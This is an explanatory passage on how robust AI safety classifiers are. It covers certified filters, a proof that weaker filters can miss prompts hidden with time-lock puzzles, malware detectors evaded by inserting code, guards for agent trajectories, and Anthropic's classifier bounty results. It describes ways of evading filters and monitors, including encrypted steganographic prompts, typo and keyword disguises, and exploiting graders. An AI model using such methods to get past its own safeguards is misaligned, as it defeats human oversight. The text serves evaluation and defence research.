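Much of the protection comes from a very low threshold, which Delattre and colleagues took from Chen and colleagues. The filter flags a pair if it would flag more than 0.0046% of the noisy variants, or about one in 22,000. An attack that optimised text and picture together raised the share of "safe" verdicts to about 74% within the certified limits, and to about 90% with four more tokens, but it needed 99.995% to get past the filter. The low threshold makes unsafe pairs hard to disguise, but it also blocks a safe pair unless the filter almost never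 wrongly flags its noisy variants. Calculating the full range of certificates for one input took about 500 seconds on a data-centre GPU, nearly all of it spent running the filter.

Combinations of this kind were rare in a broader test. Among 1,680 samples from another safety collection, only 7.5% were unsafe solely in combination.

### Filters weaker than the model they guard

All these certificates start from a text that the filter already judges correctly. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that a filter cannot, in general, always recognise a harmful prompt when it has much less computing time than the model behind it. For any source of varied, innocent prompts, they construct a language model and a source of harmful prompts for it. No filter that runs much faster than this model can tell the harmful prompts from the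 innocent ones.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, meaning puzzles that someone can create quickly but that take others a long time to solve, even with many computers. In the best-known kind, the creator multiplies two secret primes to get n, picks a starting number, and asks for the result of squaring it t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n at each step. With primes 5 and 11, n is 55, and squaring 2 ten times gives 16. The creator knows the primes and can use a shortcut: divide 2¹⁰ by (5 − 1)(11 − 1) = 40, which leaves 24, then compute the remainder of 2²⁴ on division by 55, which is also 16. This saves little work here but an enormous amount with very large primes and a billion squarings. Nobody has proved that solving the puzzle must be slow without being given the primes, though cryptographers widely assume it.

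In the construction, the adversary encrypts a harmful request with the puzzle's solution as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random digits. A language model normally uses random digits to choose its next word, so the adversary can substitute these and generate a prompt that reads like an innocent one. The specially built model recovers the digits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle cannot distinguish the prompt from an ordinary one. A certificate for that prompt would prove only that the filter also passes its neighbours.

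Ball and colleagues also prove other versions of the result. If the model shares a secret key with the adversary or publishes an encryption key, even a filter with more computing time than the model fails, provided that the filter's running time stays within what cryptographers consider feasible. These versions rely on more standard assumptions than the time-lock puzzle but require the model to cooperate with the adversary. Another version covers filters that rewrite prompts instead of blocking them, as long as the hidden message can survive the rewriting.

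The theorem proves that some model defeats all weaker prompt filters, but not that any existing model does. Ball and colleagues concede that their model may be contrived, but reply that theoretical weaknesses in cryptography have often become practical ones. They cite a 2016 theft of more than $60 million in which attackers exploited a flaw once regarded as a theoretical curiosity. The comparison is a reason to take the result seriously, but it doesn't indicate how likely a language model is to learn to solve the puzzles used in the proof. Ball and colleagues also treat the model itself as untrusted, so a provider that trains its own model and worries mainly about its users is in a better position than the theorem assumes.

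The prompt theorem also doesn't cover output filters, since the constructed model gives its harmful answer in plain text. Ball and colleagues prove a separate result for outputs, in which even a filter that runs longer than the model cannot recognise the harm. In that proof, whether an answer is harmful depends on a puzzle hidden inside it that nobody can solve in a feasible time. A business plan whose consequences appear only years later might fit that description, but weapon instructions that a person can read and follow don't, because a filter can read them too.

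Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe and that judgement has to be part of the model. This goes further than the theorem, which rules out a guarantee that works for every model but not a useful filter for a particular one. The prompt theorem also doesn't cover a filter as capable as the model, or a probe that reads the model's activations after the model has done the computation. Ball and colleagues object that anyone with an equally capable, trustworthy filter could use it in place of the model. But a provider may trust a classifier to recognise dangerous requests without being able to use it as a chatbot.

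## What changes when the classifier judges programs or actions?

A classifier that judges programs or actions should give the same answer to everything that does the same harm, however it is written. Researchers have studied this problem longest in malware detection, where people rewrite harmful software to get past learned detectors.

### From a feature vector to a working program

In many malware detectors, software first checks a program for a long list of features, such as the permissions it requests and the web addresses in its code, and records a 1 for each feature present and a 0 for each one absent. The classifier scores only this list of 1s and 0s, called the feature vector. Working out which entries to change is often easy, but the adversary also needs a working program whose features match the changed list.

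Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, name four constraints that anyone who studies attacks on real objects should state:

- The available transformations are the changes that the adversary can make, such as adding code but not removing it.
- Preserved behaviour means that the altered program still does what the adversary wants. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave alike, so Pierazzi and colleagues define this as passing a chosen set of tests.
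- Plausibility means that the program looks genuine to a person who inspects it.
- Survival of preprocessing means that routine cleaning, such as the removal of unused code, does not undo the change.

The paper's *Extended Version*, which Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues published in 2025, lists "absent artifacts" in place of the last constraint.

A change to the vector may not work in a real program, as a toy detector shows. The detector adds 2 if an app reads text messages, 1 if it contacts an unlisted server and 1.5 if it uses the phone's location, subtracts 4 if it shows a calendar, and flags any total above zero. A spying app that reads messages and contacts a server scores 3. Changing the calendar entry from 0 to 1 lowers the total to −1. But if the calendar code that the adversary adds also uses the phone's location, the real app scores 0.5 and the detector still flags it. Changing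 the entry for text messages to 0 would also lower the total, but an app without that feature couldn't steal messages.

Pierazzi and colleagues call the unplanned changes side-effect features. If x is the original vector, δ the planned change and η the side effects, the altered program has the vector

x + δ + η.

Side effects may raise or lower the score, and the adversary usually can't calculate them without building the program. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a program can evade the detector only if some permitted change to its feature vector would evade it. A proof that no such change exists would therefore also apply to real inputs, but an attack that succeeds on the vector might not work on a real input, as with a ball in embedding space.

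The researchers tested the framework on DREBIN, a published research detector of Android malware that adds up feature weights, and on a hardened version that spreads the weights more evenly, so that an adversary has to change more features. The data were 152,632 harmless and 17,625 malicious apps from 2017 and 2018, with two-thirds used for training. The attack used full knowledge of the detector. It copied pieces of code from real harmless apps into malicious ones and made sure the added code never ran, so the malicious behaviour stayed the same. The researchers then installed and started the altered apps on a simulated phone, a basic check that doesn't exercise every function.

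| | Original detector | Hardened version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious apps in the test | 5,952 | 5,952 |
| Flagged before the attack | 5,330 | 4,108 |
| Still flagged after a completed alteration | 0 | 0 |

The last row leaves out apps on which the program-analysis software failed, so the attack didn't produce a working result for every app. Inserting the code usually took less than 100 seconds and never more than about 33 minutes. The hardened version forced the attack to add more features, but the altered apps had much the same general statistics as those made to fool the original. Counting changed features therefore overstated the protection. The hardened version also missed about three times as many unaltered malicious apps as the original did.

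Pierazzi and colleagues discuss a defence in which adding a feature can only raise the maliciousness score, which would stop any attack that only adds code. In tests on Windows malware that they cite, such a classifier had many false positives and its detection rate fell by 13% on average. They also planned to examine whether an adversary could evade it by starting with a harmless app and adding a small malicious part. *DroidBreaker* (2026) continues this line of work on real Android apps.

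### How much of a file does a certificate cover?

Huang and colleagues developed *RS-Del*, the deletion smoothing described earlier, for MalConv, a detector that reads a Windows program as a sequence of bytes. Here one edit inserts, deletes or replaces a single byte. The smoothed detector was correct on 91% of the test files with a certificate of at least 128 bytes. The table shows how the deletion rate affected accuracy and certificate size on one of their two collections.

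| Deletion rate | Accuracy | Median bytes certified | Median share of the file |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No smoothing | 98.9% | none | none |
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 | 0.002% |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 | 0.026% |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 | 0.056% |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 | 0.227% |

Programs tolerate higher deletion rates than news reports because programs are much longer. Deleting 99.5% of a 250,000-byte file still leaves about 1,250 bytes.

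Huang and colleagues calculate that a certificate of 128 bytes covers more than 10⁶⁰⁶ files around a 10-kilobyte program, mostly because each edit can have many values and positions. But 137 bytes is only about one byte in 1,800 of the whole file. Adding one small picture to a program, or recompiling it with different settings, can change thousands of bytes without changing its behaviour. The certificate covers none of those versions, although it does cover a great many files that no longer run.

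At a deletion rate of 99.5%, no certificate can exceed 138 bytes with the usual threshold. Lowering the threshold raised the median certificate for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes with the same accuracy, but that is about 0.25% of a typical file.

Small changes do matter to some detectors. Many companies scan for malware with YARA rules, patterns that analysts write by hand. When Huang and colleagues ran a large set of them, 83% of the matches depended on fewer than 128 bytes, so an edit of that size would defeat most rules. They also tried six published attacks on MalConv with no limit on the number of edits. Smoothing gave the lower attack success rate in four of the six. Four of the attacks made changes well beyond the certified distance, so the proof can't account for all of this protection.

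Other malware certificates cover different sets of changes. *DRSM*, from 2024, covers changes confined to one continuous block of bytes. In a simple version, the detector divides the file into 20 windows, classifies each separately and takes the majority result. If it classifies 15 windows as malicious and the block can overlap at most two of them, at least 13 are still classified as malicious after the attack, which is a majority. Huang and colleagues object that many published attacks change more than one block. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) applies smoothing to a program's features instead. A guarantee about programs would also require knowing how many features a change to the code can affect, including through side effects.

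### When are two sequences of actions equivalent?

An AI agent acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to other software, such as "send this e-mail" or "delete that file". A trajectory is the record of a whole task: the user's request, the agent's tool calls and their results.

Let s be the state of the environment when the agent starts, including its files, accounts and access rights, and let E(s, a) be everything that happens when the agent carries out the action sequence a from there. If a causes a harm h, the perturbation set is

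{a′ : E(s, a′) includes h}.

Whether an action is harmful depends on the state s, which the log may not show. Suppose an agent copies a salary list into a folder called "Team". If only the payroll staff can open the folder, the copy is harmless, but if the whole company can, the agent has disclosed everybody's pay. The log may be identical in both cases. Logs can also differ while the effect stays the same, as when an agent deletes a folder in one call or deletes its files one at a time. Edit distance between logs is a poor guide to how much their effects differ, since changing one digit of an account number can send the money to somebody else.

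To check whether two action sequences are equivalent, a tester can run both in a sandbox, a copy of the environment cut off from real accounts, and compare the resulting states. Reading the two logs can't settle the question, just as reading two programs can't settle whether they are equivalent.

Whether an effect is harmful also depends on what the user authorised. In the training data for *MobileGrail* (2026), a guard for agents that operate phones, a program records the effect of each action, and a trajectory counts as unsafe only if an effect exceeds the user's authorisation. Each unsafe trajectory is paired with one that performs the same operation but is safe, either because the user asked for the operation or because its content is permissible. A guard that always flagged the operation would be wrong about one trajectory in every pair. *UniGuard* (2026) describes PolicyGuardBench,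 a benchmark in which the guard receives a written policy with each trajectory and decides whether the agent broke that policy.

*Lumen-bench* (2026) shows that it is hard to judge whether a tool call is harmful from its form alone. A model that is asked to delete evidence under subpoena may call a tool to check what the request involves or to alert the compliance department, so counting every call as harmful would wrongly include these. The benchmark therefore removes calls that only read data, which cuts 17,791 cases to 16,878, and then calls without a substantial argument, which leaves 16,822. Together, these mechanical filters remove only about 5% of the cases. A language model makes the final decision after reading the request, the answer and the call together.

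A guard needs information about the state for the same reason. The guard in *OSGuard* (2026) receives the user's instruction, the current state of the interface and the proposed action, and labels the action as allowed, unrelated or unsafe.

### Scoring steps or whole trajectories

A guard can score each step by itself and flag the trajectory if any step exceeds the threshold t, or it can give the whole trajectory one score:

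step scoring: max f(aᵢ) > t

trajectory scoring: f(a₁, …, aₙ) > t.

In an invented test, 1,000 trajectories are safe and 100 are unsafe, and each has ten steps. In 50 of the unsafe trajectories, one step is plainly harmful. In the other 50, every step looks ordinary, but the steps are harmful in combination. A step guard catches 90% of the plainly harmful steps and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones. If its errors are independent, it flags 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, of the safe trajectories. With a higher threshold for flagging, it wrongly flags only 0.2% of ordinary steps but catches 80% of the plainly harmful ones. A trajectory guard flags 2% of the safe trajectories and catches 70% of each kind of unsafe trajectory.

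| Guard | Safe trajectories flagged, of 1,000 | One harmful step: missed, of 50 | Harmful combination: missed, of 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steps, looser threshold | 96 | 5 | 45 |
| Steps, stricter threshold | 20 | 10 | 49 |
| Whole trajectory | 20 | 15 | 15 |

With these numbers, the trajectory guard misses 30 unsafe trajectories and the stricter step guard misses 59, with the same number of false positives. If nearly all harm came from single steps, the step guard would be the better choice. Step guards also flag a larger share of safe trajectories as trajectories get longer. Over 50 steps, the looser step guard would flag 39% of them and the stricter one 10%.

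Harmful combinations also occur in tests of real systems. *SciTrace* (2026), a paper on agents for scientific work, reports tasks in which a monitor approved each call on its own, but a language model judged the whole trajectory unsafe.

Step scoring can block a call before the software runs it, whereas a verdict on a completed trajectory comes too late to do so. *ToolSafe* (2026) therefore labels individual calls and tests whether a guard recognises the unsafe ones before execution. A guard can combine the two approaches by scoring the whole trajectory so far before each new call, but, as with erase-and-check, the extra checks can add false alarms and computation.

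The choice also affects how to read published error rates. *EMBGuard* (2026), a guard for agents that act in physical settings, treats each step as a separate test case, with exactly one risky step in each trajectory. *DreamGuard* (2026) counts a trajectory as flagged if the guard intervenes at any step. The looser step guard above would have a false positive rate of 1% under the first convention and 9.6% under the second. The second convention also counts some false alarms as catches. In the invented test, about five of the harmful combinations count as caught only because the step guard wrongly flags an ordinary step in them. *MobileGrail* records which step did the harm, so a tester can check whether an alarm came in time.

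### How well do detectors recognise unsafe actions?

*ATBench* (Li, Luo et al., 2026) tested general language models and guard models on 1,000 simulated trajectories, 503 safe and 497 unsafe. The trajectories average nine turns, and in some of them a risk planted early takes effect only several turns later. Many come in pairs, one safe and one unsafe, built from the same scenario. People checked every label. The table gives the share of unsafe trajectories that each model flagged and the share of safe ones it flagged, which is calculated from the published precision and recall. The second column is approximate because the published accuracy figures for some guard models don't quite agree with their precision and recall.

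| Model | Unsafe trajectories flagged | Safe trajectories flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 40% |
| AgentDoG | 88.9% | 61% |
| ShieldAgent | 81.4% | 58% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 30.9% | 17% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.8% | under 1% |
| Qwen3-Guard | 0.4% | under 1% |

ShieldAgent and AgentDoG, which are guards for agents, flag most of the unsafe trajectories but also more than half of the safe ones. The last three guards, which judge messages, miss most of the unsafe trajectories. These error rates are too high for any of the models to screen ordinary traffic. If one trajectory in 1,000 were unsafe, Gemini 3.1 Pro would raise about 300 false alarms for each unsafe trajectory it caught. Newer models may well do better. The benchmark also probably contains harder safe cases than everyday use does, because half its trajectories are unsafe by design.

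*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) also tested Llama Guard 3. The guard flagged 85% of a curated set of violations and wrongly blocked 9% of harmless cases. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents attacked through the data they read, it flagged 54% of the planted instructions and wrongly blocked 10% of harmless cases. Together with the 3.8% that Li and colleagues found, these results show that a guard's recall on one kind of violation is a poor guide to its recall on another. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the tests also gave the guard different material to read.

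*Agent Safety From Within* (2026) offers a reason for the poor transfer. Most guard models learn from unsafe messages, where the harmful content is in the text. A tool call can be unsafe because it exceeds the agent's authorisation, or because the instruction came from a web page instead of the user, and the call's wording may not show either fact.

The errors listed in *StepGuard* (2026) fit this explanation. Harmless uses of sensitive tools made up 43.6% of the guard's false positives, and another 25.7% were cases in which something suspicious appeared but the agent handled it safely. Among the misses, 19.8% involved malicious intent that the guard didn't recognise. Misunderstood tools, misjudged limits of authorisation or privacy, and risks that built up over several steps each accounted for 17.5%.

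Li and colleagues built the trajectories from a list of risks and did not search for trajectories that a particular guard would miss, so their figures are average-case results.

### Certificates for actions

Very few certified results exist for classifiers of agent actions. None of the detectors above comes with a proof that it flags every action sequence that produces a given harmful effect.

Deletion smoothing could treat each tool call as one element of a sequence, but it would give little protection against a harmful combination. Suppose a trajectory is harmful because of three particular steps, and the base classifier flags a variant only if all three remain. With deletion rate q, the smoothed score is (1 − q)³. By the formula given earlier, the score after one replaced step is then only guaranteed to be at least

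(1 − q)³ − (1 − q),

which is below zero for every rate between 0 and 1. No threshold can therefore certify even one replacement. This isn't a fault in the proof, because replacing one of the three steps could make the trajectory harmless. A useful certificate would have to cover the other sequences that lead to the same harm, and edit distance doesn't pick those out.

*What Can Be Enforced?* sets out a theory of certified runtime safety for agents that use tools, but what a guard can enforce in that theory still depends on how well it distinguishes the relevant violations from ordinary actions. A provider can guarantee that an agent without access to a payment system makes no payments, but that guarantee comes from the agent's permissions and does not depend on a classifier.

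## How robust are the classifiers in use, and how well is that known?

Robustness certificates cover only small sets of inputs, so most of what people know about the robustness of classifiers in use comes from attacking them. A failed attack is stronger evidence of robustness when the attackers searched well.

### What a sound test includes

A tester should use adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence. In tests by Chen and colleagues, a filter for improbable text stopped nearly all attacks designed without regard to it and none of those designed to account for it. A tester who only replays attacks collected against other systems will get something like the first result.

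The attack should also target the system as the provider runs it, with all its classifiers and thresholds. In a chain of two classifiers, an unsafe text that the first doesn't flag never reaches the second. If the first misses 2% of unsafe texts and the second misses 1% of those it receives, the chain misses about 3%. Testing only the second would reveal about a third of the misses.

Testers also need to state the attackers' budget and knowledge. Plotting successes against effort is more informative than reporting a single success rate, because the plot shows whether the attackers were still finding new failures when they stopped.

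A miss rate means little unless the tester also reports false positives at the same threshold, because a classifier that flags everything never misses an unsafe text. False positives on ordinary traffic show how many users will be wrongly flagged. Testing on safe texts close to the forbidden topic, such as chemistry homework, shows whether the classifier can distinguish them from unsafe ones.

### Failures too rare to count

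If a classifier's miss rate is p, the chance that it flags all n unsafe texts in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so a tester who sees no misses can claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 3/n. Three hundred tests without a miss support a claim of less than 1%. A claim of less than one in a million would take three million unsafe texts, and someone would have to check that each was unsafe. Even then, the claim would not cover texts that an adversary picks because the classifier misses them.

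Some methods can estimate probabilities far too small for ordinary sampling. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton compared two kinds in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution q in which failures are common, then corrects for this. If p(x) is the probability of an input in ordinary use, the estimate is

(1/n) Σ F(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

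where F is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Take the Alignment Research Center's example of a catastrophe that needs 20 features together, each present in one input out of 100. If the tester makes each feature present 90% of the time, about 12% of the inputs have all 20. Each of these counts with a weight of (0.01/0.9)²⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻⁴⁰, and a few hundred draws give an estimate close to the true rate of 10⁻⁴⁰. But the tester first has to work out which features to make common, and an adversary has to do the same search.

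Activation extrapolation instead fits a smooth distribution to the model's internal numbers on ordinary inputs, then calculates how much of it lies in the failing region. Suppose a classifier's scores for unsafe texts average 5 above the threshold, with a standard deviation of 1. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the classifier misses about one unsafe text in 3.5 million. This method can estimate the failure rate before anyone has found a failure, but the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the distribution's tail, where there is no data.

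Wu and Hilton tried both methods on small language models, where they could check the estimates by drawing a huge number of samples. Both did better than ordinary sampling with the same computation, and importance sampling did best. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues measured how likely each of many queries was to produce a harmful answer. The highest of these probabilities grew as they added queries, and they used that growth to forecast behaviour across up to a thousand times as many. These methods assume a fixed source of inputs, so the forecasts may fail once users start copying a strategy that works.

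### Guard models on shared tests

Bassani and Sanchez (2025), in *On Guardrail Models’ Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, tested 15 guard models. They altered unsafe texts in simple ways, such as adding typing errors or disguising keywords, and also tried attacks that exploit a language model's tendency to follow instructions. Simple alterations got past most of the guards. A single adversarial token made them misclassify the text 44.5% of the time on average.

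*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models with public weights on 1,445 prompts, 145 of them written for the study. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate overall, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones.

Accuracy on the two sets is not directly comparable because about 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are safe, but only 10 of the 145 new ones are. A guard that labeled every prompt safe would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one. The table therefore separates the two kinds of error for six of the guards. Its last two columns follow from Young's totals, and the ranges cover every possible result on the ten new safe prompts.

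| Guard model | Safe prompts not passed | Unsafe public prompts flagged | Unsafe new prompts flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 9% | about 90% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 8% | about 84% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 12% | about 82% | 43–50% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 34% | about 50% | 46–53% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 4% | about 33% | 24–32% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 3% | about 22% | 19–27% |

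The three guards with the best overall scores did much worse on the new prompts. Llama Guard 3's accuracy fell by 26 points, but mainly because the new set contains few safe prompts. It flagged only about a fifth of the unsafe prompts in either set.

Young recommends judging guards mainly by how little their accuracy falls on new prompts, and suggests that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, whose accuracy fell least, may be a better choice against new attacks. But this guard caught only about half of the unsafe prompts in either set and did not pass a third of the safe ones. Overall accuracy isn't a good measure either, because 65% of the prompts are unsafe and a guard that flagged everything would have been more accurate than seven of the ten guards.

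The same problem affects a comparison of model sizes. Llama Guard 3 scored 59.9% with one billion parameters and 48.4% with eight billion. Young takes this as a sign that larger guards may be worse. The smaller version caught more unsafe prompts, but it failed to pass 36% of the safe ones, compared with 3% for the larger. Comparing the two at the same false positive rate would show which better separates safe from unsafe prompts.

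Nobody knows how much of the fall on new prompts comes from guards having seen the public prompts in training. Young suspects that they had, but concedes that the study can't prove it. The new prompts are also less blunt, and many present a request as research or business. Some are arguably harmless, such as the paper's example asking which security mechanisms protect against social engineering (manipulating people into giving away access). The people who labelled the new prompts agreed closely with one another, but a guard's developer may have defined harmful prompts differently.

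Two guards also sometimes failed by answering a harmful prompt, as a chatbot would, instead of labelling it. Young counted such answers in 13.6% of the responses from NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B and 11.1% of those from Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B. A provider can limit the damage by never showing a guard's output to users and by treating anything other than a clear "safe" as a flag, which produces more false positives.

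A guard's accuracy can also depend on how its instructions are worded. Across seven wordings of the task, the accuracy of Google's ShieldGemma-2B ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, while that of Qwen3Guard-8B varied by only one point. A tester who uses a different template from the provider's may therefore get noticeably different results.

### When the judge is wrong

An attack on a guarded chatbot can produce thousands of answers, and testers usually have a language model judge which are harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked four such judges against 6,642 human labels. The answers came from four open-weight models, which the researchers attacked in several ways or asked directly. People rated each answer from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and ratings of 3 or higher counted as harmful.

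On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges were right only slightly more than half the time. Moving the threshold didn't help. On one model's answers, the probability that one judge ranked a random harmful answer above a random harmless one was between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack. Guessing would give 0.5. Combining judges didn't solve the problem, because they were almost unanimously wrong on some kinds of request.

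These figures exaggerate how bad the judges are in general, because people labeled only the answers that a fifth judge had already flagged. This removed most of the plain refusals, on which the judges would probably do much better. But errors on the flagged answers matter most, because those answers raise an attack's measured success rate.

Small error rates add up when an attack makes many attempts. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, and the chatbot never gives a harmful one. After 1,000 attempts at a request, the chance of at least one false success is 63%, and after 10,000 it is over 99.9%. One attack in the study, Best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 randomly altered attempts per request. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate according to the judge, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged answers that were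 actually harmful.

The researchers recommend collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first. If 30% of flagged answers are really harmful and the errors are independent, the chance of finding at least one harmful answer is 30% with one flagged answer and about 66% with three.

Judge errors can make a classifier look less or more robust than it is. A false success counts as a miss even though the classifier was right to let the answer through. If the judge overlooks a harmful answer, a real miss goes uncounted. The study provides little evidence on how often this happens, because people didn't label the answers that the fifth judge had passed. Providers can also use one of the four judges, Llama Guard 3, to screen a chatbot's answers, and it may make the same mistakes there.

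### False alarms made on purpose

Most tests measure false positives only on ordinary data, but an adversary can also search for inputs that cause them. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, altered harmless pictures so slightly that people wouldn't notice, and got four guard models for pictures and text to flag them as unsafe. In their scenario, an attacker puts such pictures on public websites. When other people download them and send them to a chatbot with innocent questions, the guard blocks the requests.

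The attacker can't know what users will ask, so the method moves a picture's internal representation towards the typical representation of many unsafe pictures, which guards tend to flag whatever text accompanies them. It also adjusts the picture against a set of sample questions. It succeeded 78% to 84% of the time with simulated users' questions. The attacker in these tests had the guard's weights, which is realistic for guards with public weights.

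In a text version, an attacker might hide words in a document so that a guard blocks everyone who asks about it. This does less damage than a missed weapon request, but a provider whose users keep complaining may raise the threshold or switch the guard off, which would make misses more likely.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

The most detailed public evidence about classifiers in a commercial product comes from Anthropic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It focuses on universal jailbreaks, because an amateur needs reliable answers to many questions to carry out a complex process. A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that gets past a model's safeguards on most harmful requests in a domain.

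Training starts from a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of forbidden topics, such as acquiring restricted chemicals, and permitted ones, such as explaining school chemistry. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers on both kinds of topic. Programs then translate, paraphrase and disguise these texts, and a language model writes further attacks based on descriptions of known ones. To forbid a new topic, the developers add a rule and generate new data.

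Besides an input classifier, the system has an output classifier that scores the answer after every token, so it can stop an answer partway through. Since the system can't take back text it has already shown, the score that matters after t tokens is the highest so far:

pₜ = max { σ(z₁), …, σ(zₜ) }.

Here zᵢ is the classifier's total after token i, and σ is the sigmoid function. Training on this maximum can be unstable, because only the highest-scoring token affects the weights. The developers therefore first train on each token's score and gradually shift to the maximum.

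Anthropic then invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. They knew the system's architecture and could earn up to $15,000 for a strategy that got answers to ten forbidden questions. After a first submission, they usually learned which answers had counted and could try again. The researchers estimate that participants spent about 4,700 hours on the task, with a range of 3,200 to 7,400.

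None of the 113 reports had answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. Nine had answers to more than six at that level. When the researchers required full detail, no report had answers to more than five questions, and the best participant had answers to six across all their reports.

This robustness came with many false positives. The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chatbot site, far too much for a product. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version, aimed at chemical weapons, and tested it on attacks that a program had assembled from known components. It blocked over 95% of attacks of kinds left out of its training data, compared with 14% for the same chatbot without classifiers. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000, and needed 23.7% more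 computation. The strong result against human attackers and the low refusal rate therefore come from different systems. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that participants in a bounty programme found one universal jailbreak against the first generation.

On a random sample of the participants' attacks, the contribution of each part was easier to see:

| System | Attacks that succeeded |
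| --- | --- |
| Model without safety training | about 16% |
| Model with safety training | about 14% |
| With the input classifier added | 2% |
| With both classifiers | 0.5% |

The classifiers made much more difference than the model's own training. Even the unprotected model gave a harmful answer to only 16% of the attacks, probably because the participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the classifiers.

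The grading was a weak point too. A language model awarded points for each item of expected information in an answer. According to Sharma and colleagues, the most successful participants mainly exploited this scheme, either by turning the question into a harmless one or by getting very long answers, which collected more points. Some of the measured successes were therefore probably not dangerous. One apparent universal jailbreak came from a programming error in the software around the output classifier, which let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer.

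### Probes and the second generation

Anthropic introduced the exchange classifier described earlier because attackers had exploited the output classifier's inability to see the request. Such attacks also make the chatbot less useful. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and 49% with another. Cunningham and colleagues find little reassurance in this, because the difference between the two suggests that someone could find an attack that reduces accuracy less.

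Reading the whole exchange increased the classifiers' compute use by half, so the team turned to linear probes. They calculate that for a model with 27 billion parameters, a probe on all layers needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

A probe has to score an answer before it is complete, although the training label applies to the whole exchange. If two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to describe a weapon, ordinary training would push the score for the shared paragraph towards 0.5, because the paragraph is labelled harmful in one case and harmless in the other.

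The team made two changes to deal with this. First, they average the probe's totals over 16 neighbouring tokens, so that one odd token can't trigger a flag. Second, they weight the loss at each position t by

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ),

where z̄ₜ is the averaged total and τ a constant that the team set to 1. If three positions have totals of −2, −1 and 3, they get weights of 0.7%, 1.8% and 97.6%. The probe can therefore give the harmless opening a low score with almost no penalty. In a safe exchange, a confident false alarm gets nearly all the weight, and the probe learns to avoid it.

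The team tested the probe on about 7,000 stored exchanges from human attackers whose work was not in its training data. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the probe, slightly more than against a separate classifier that uses much more compute. Combining the two worked better than either alone because they tended to make different mistakes. The probe flagged more harmless science questions than the separate classifier did.

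In the final system, the probe reads every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to the separate classifier. For those, the system combines the two totals:

z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier.

Anthropic argues that internal activations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than a model's final answer. The stored attacks are weak evidence for this claim because people wrote them to attack other systems. The later human attacks on the complete system are better evidence, but the attackers had no access to the activations. An attack that used the probe's gradients would test the claim more directly.

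### How much more robust is the new system?

Anthropic had people attack four systems, including its rebuilt version of the first generation, to try to get answers to eight forbidden questions. The maximum reward ranged from $25,000 to $35,000 depending on the campaign. An attack counted as a high-risk finding if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

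| System | Computing cost relative to first generation | High-risk findings | Queries | Findings per 1,000 queries | Production traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First generation, rebuilt | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two separate classifiers in a chain | 28% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

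The saving in computation is large and easy to verify. The classifiers now add about 1% to the computation needed to run the chatbot. The size of the improvement in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes a fall of 87% from the published 0.38%, but the fall is about a third when compared with the rebuilt first generation. The two intermediate systems also refused less than the final one.

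The evidence on robustness is weaker. At the first generation's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 high-risk findings on average. If findings occur independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of one or none is

e^−3.7 × (1 + 3.7) ≈ 12%.

This calculation treats the old rate as exactly known. Allowing for the uncertainty in that rate, which is based on 13 findings, raises the chance that a system no better than the old one would do this well in a campaign to about 15%.

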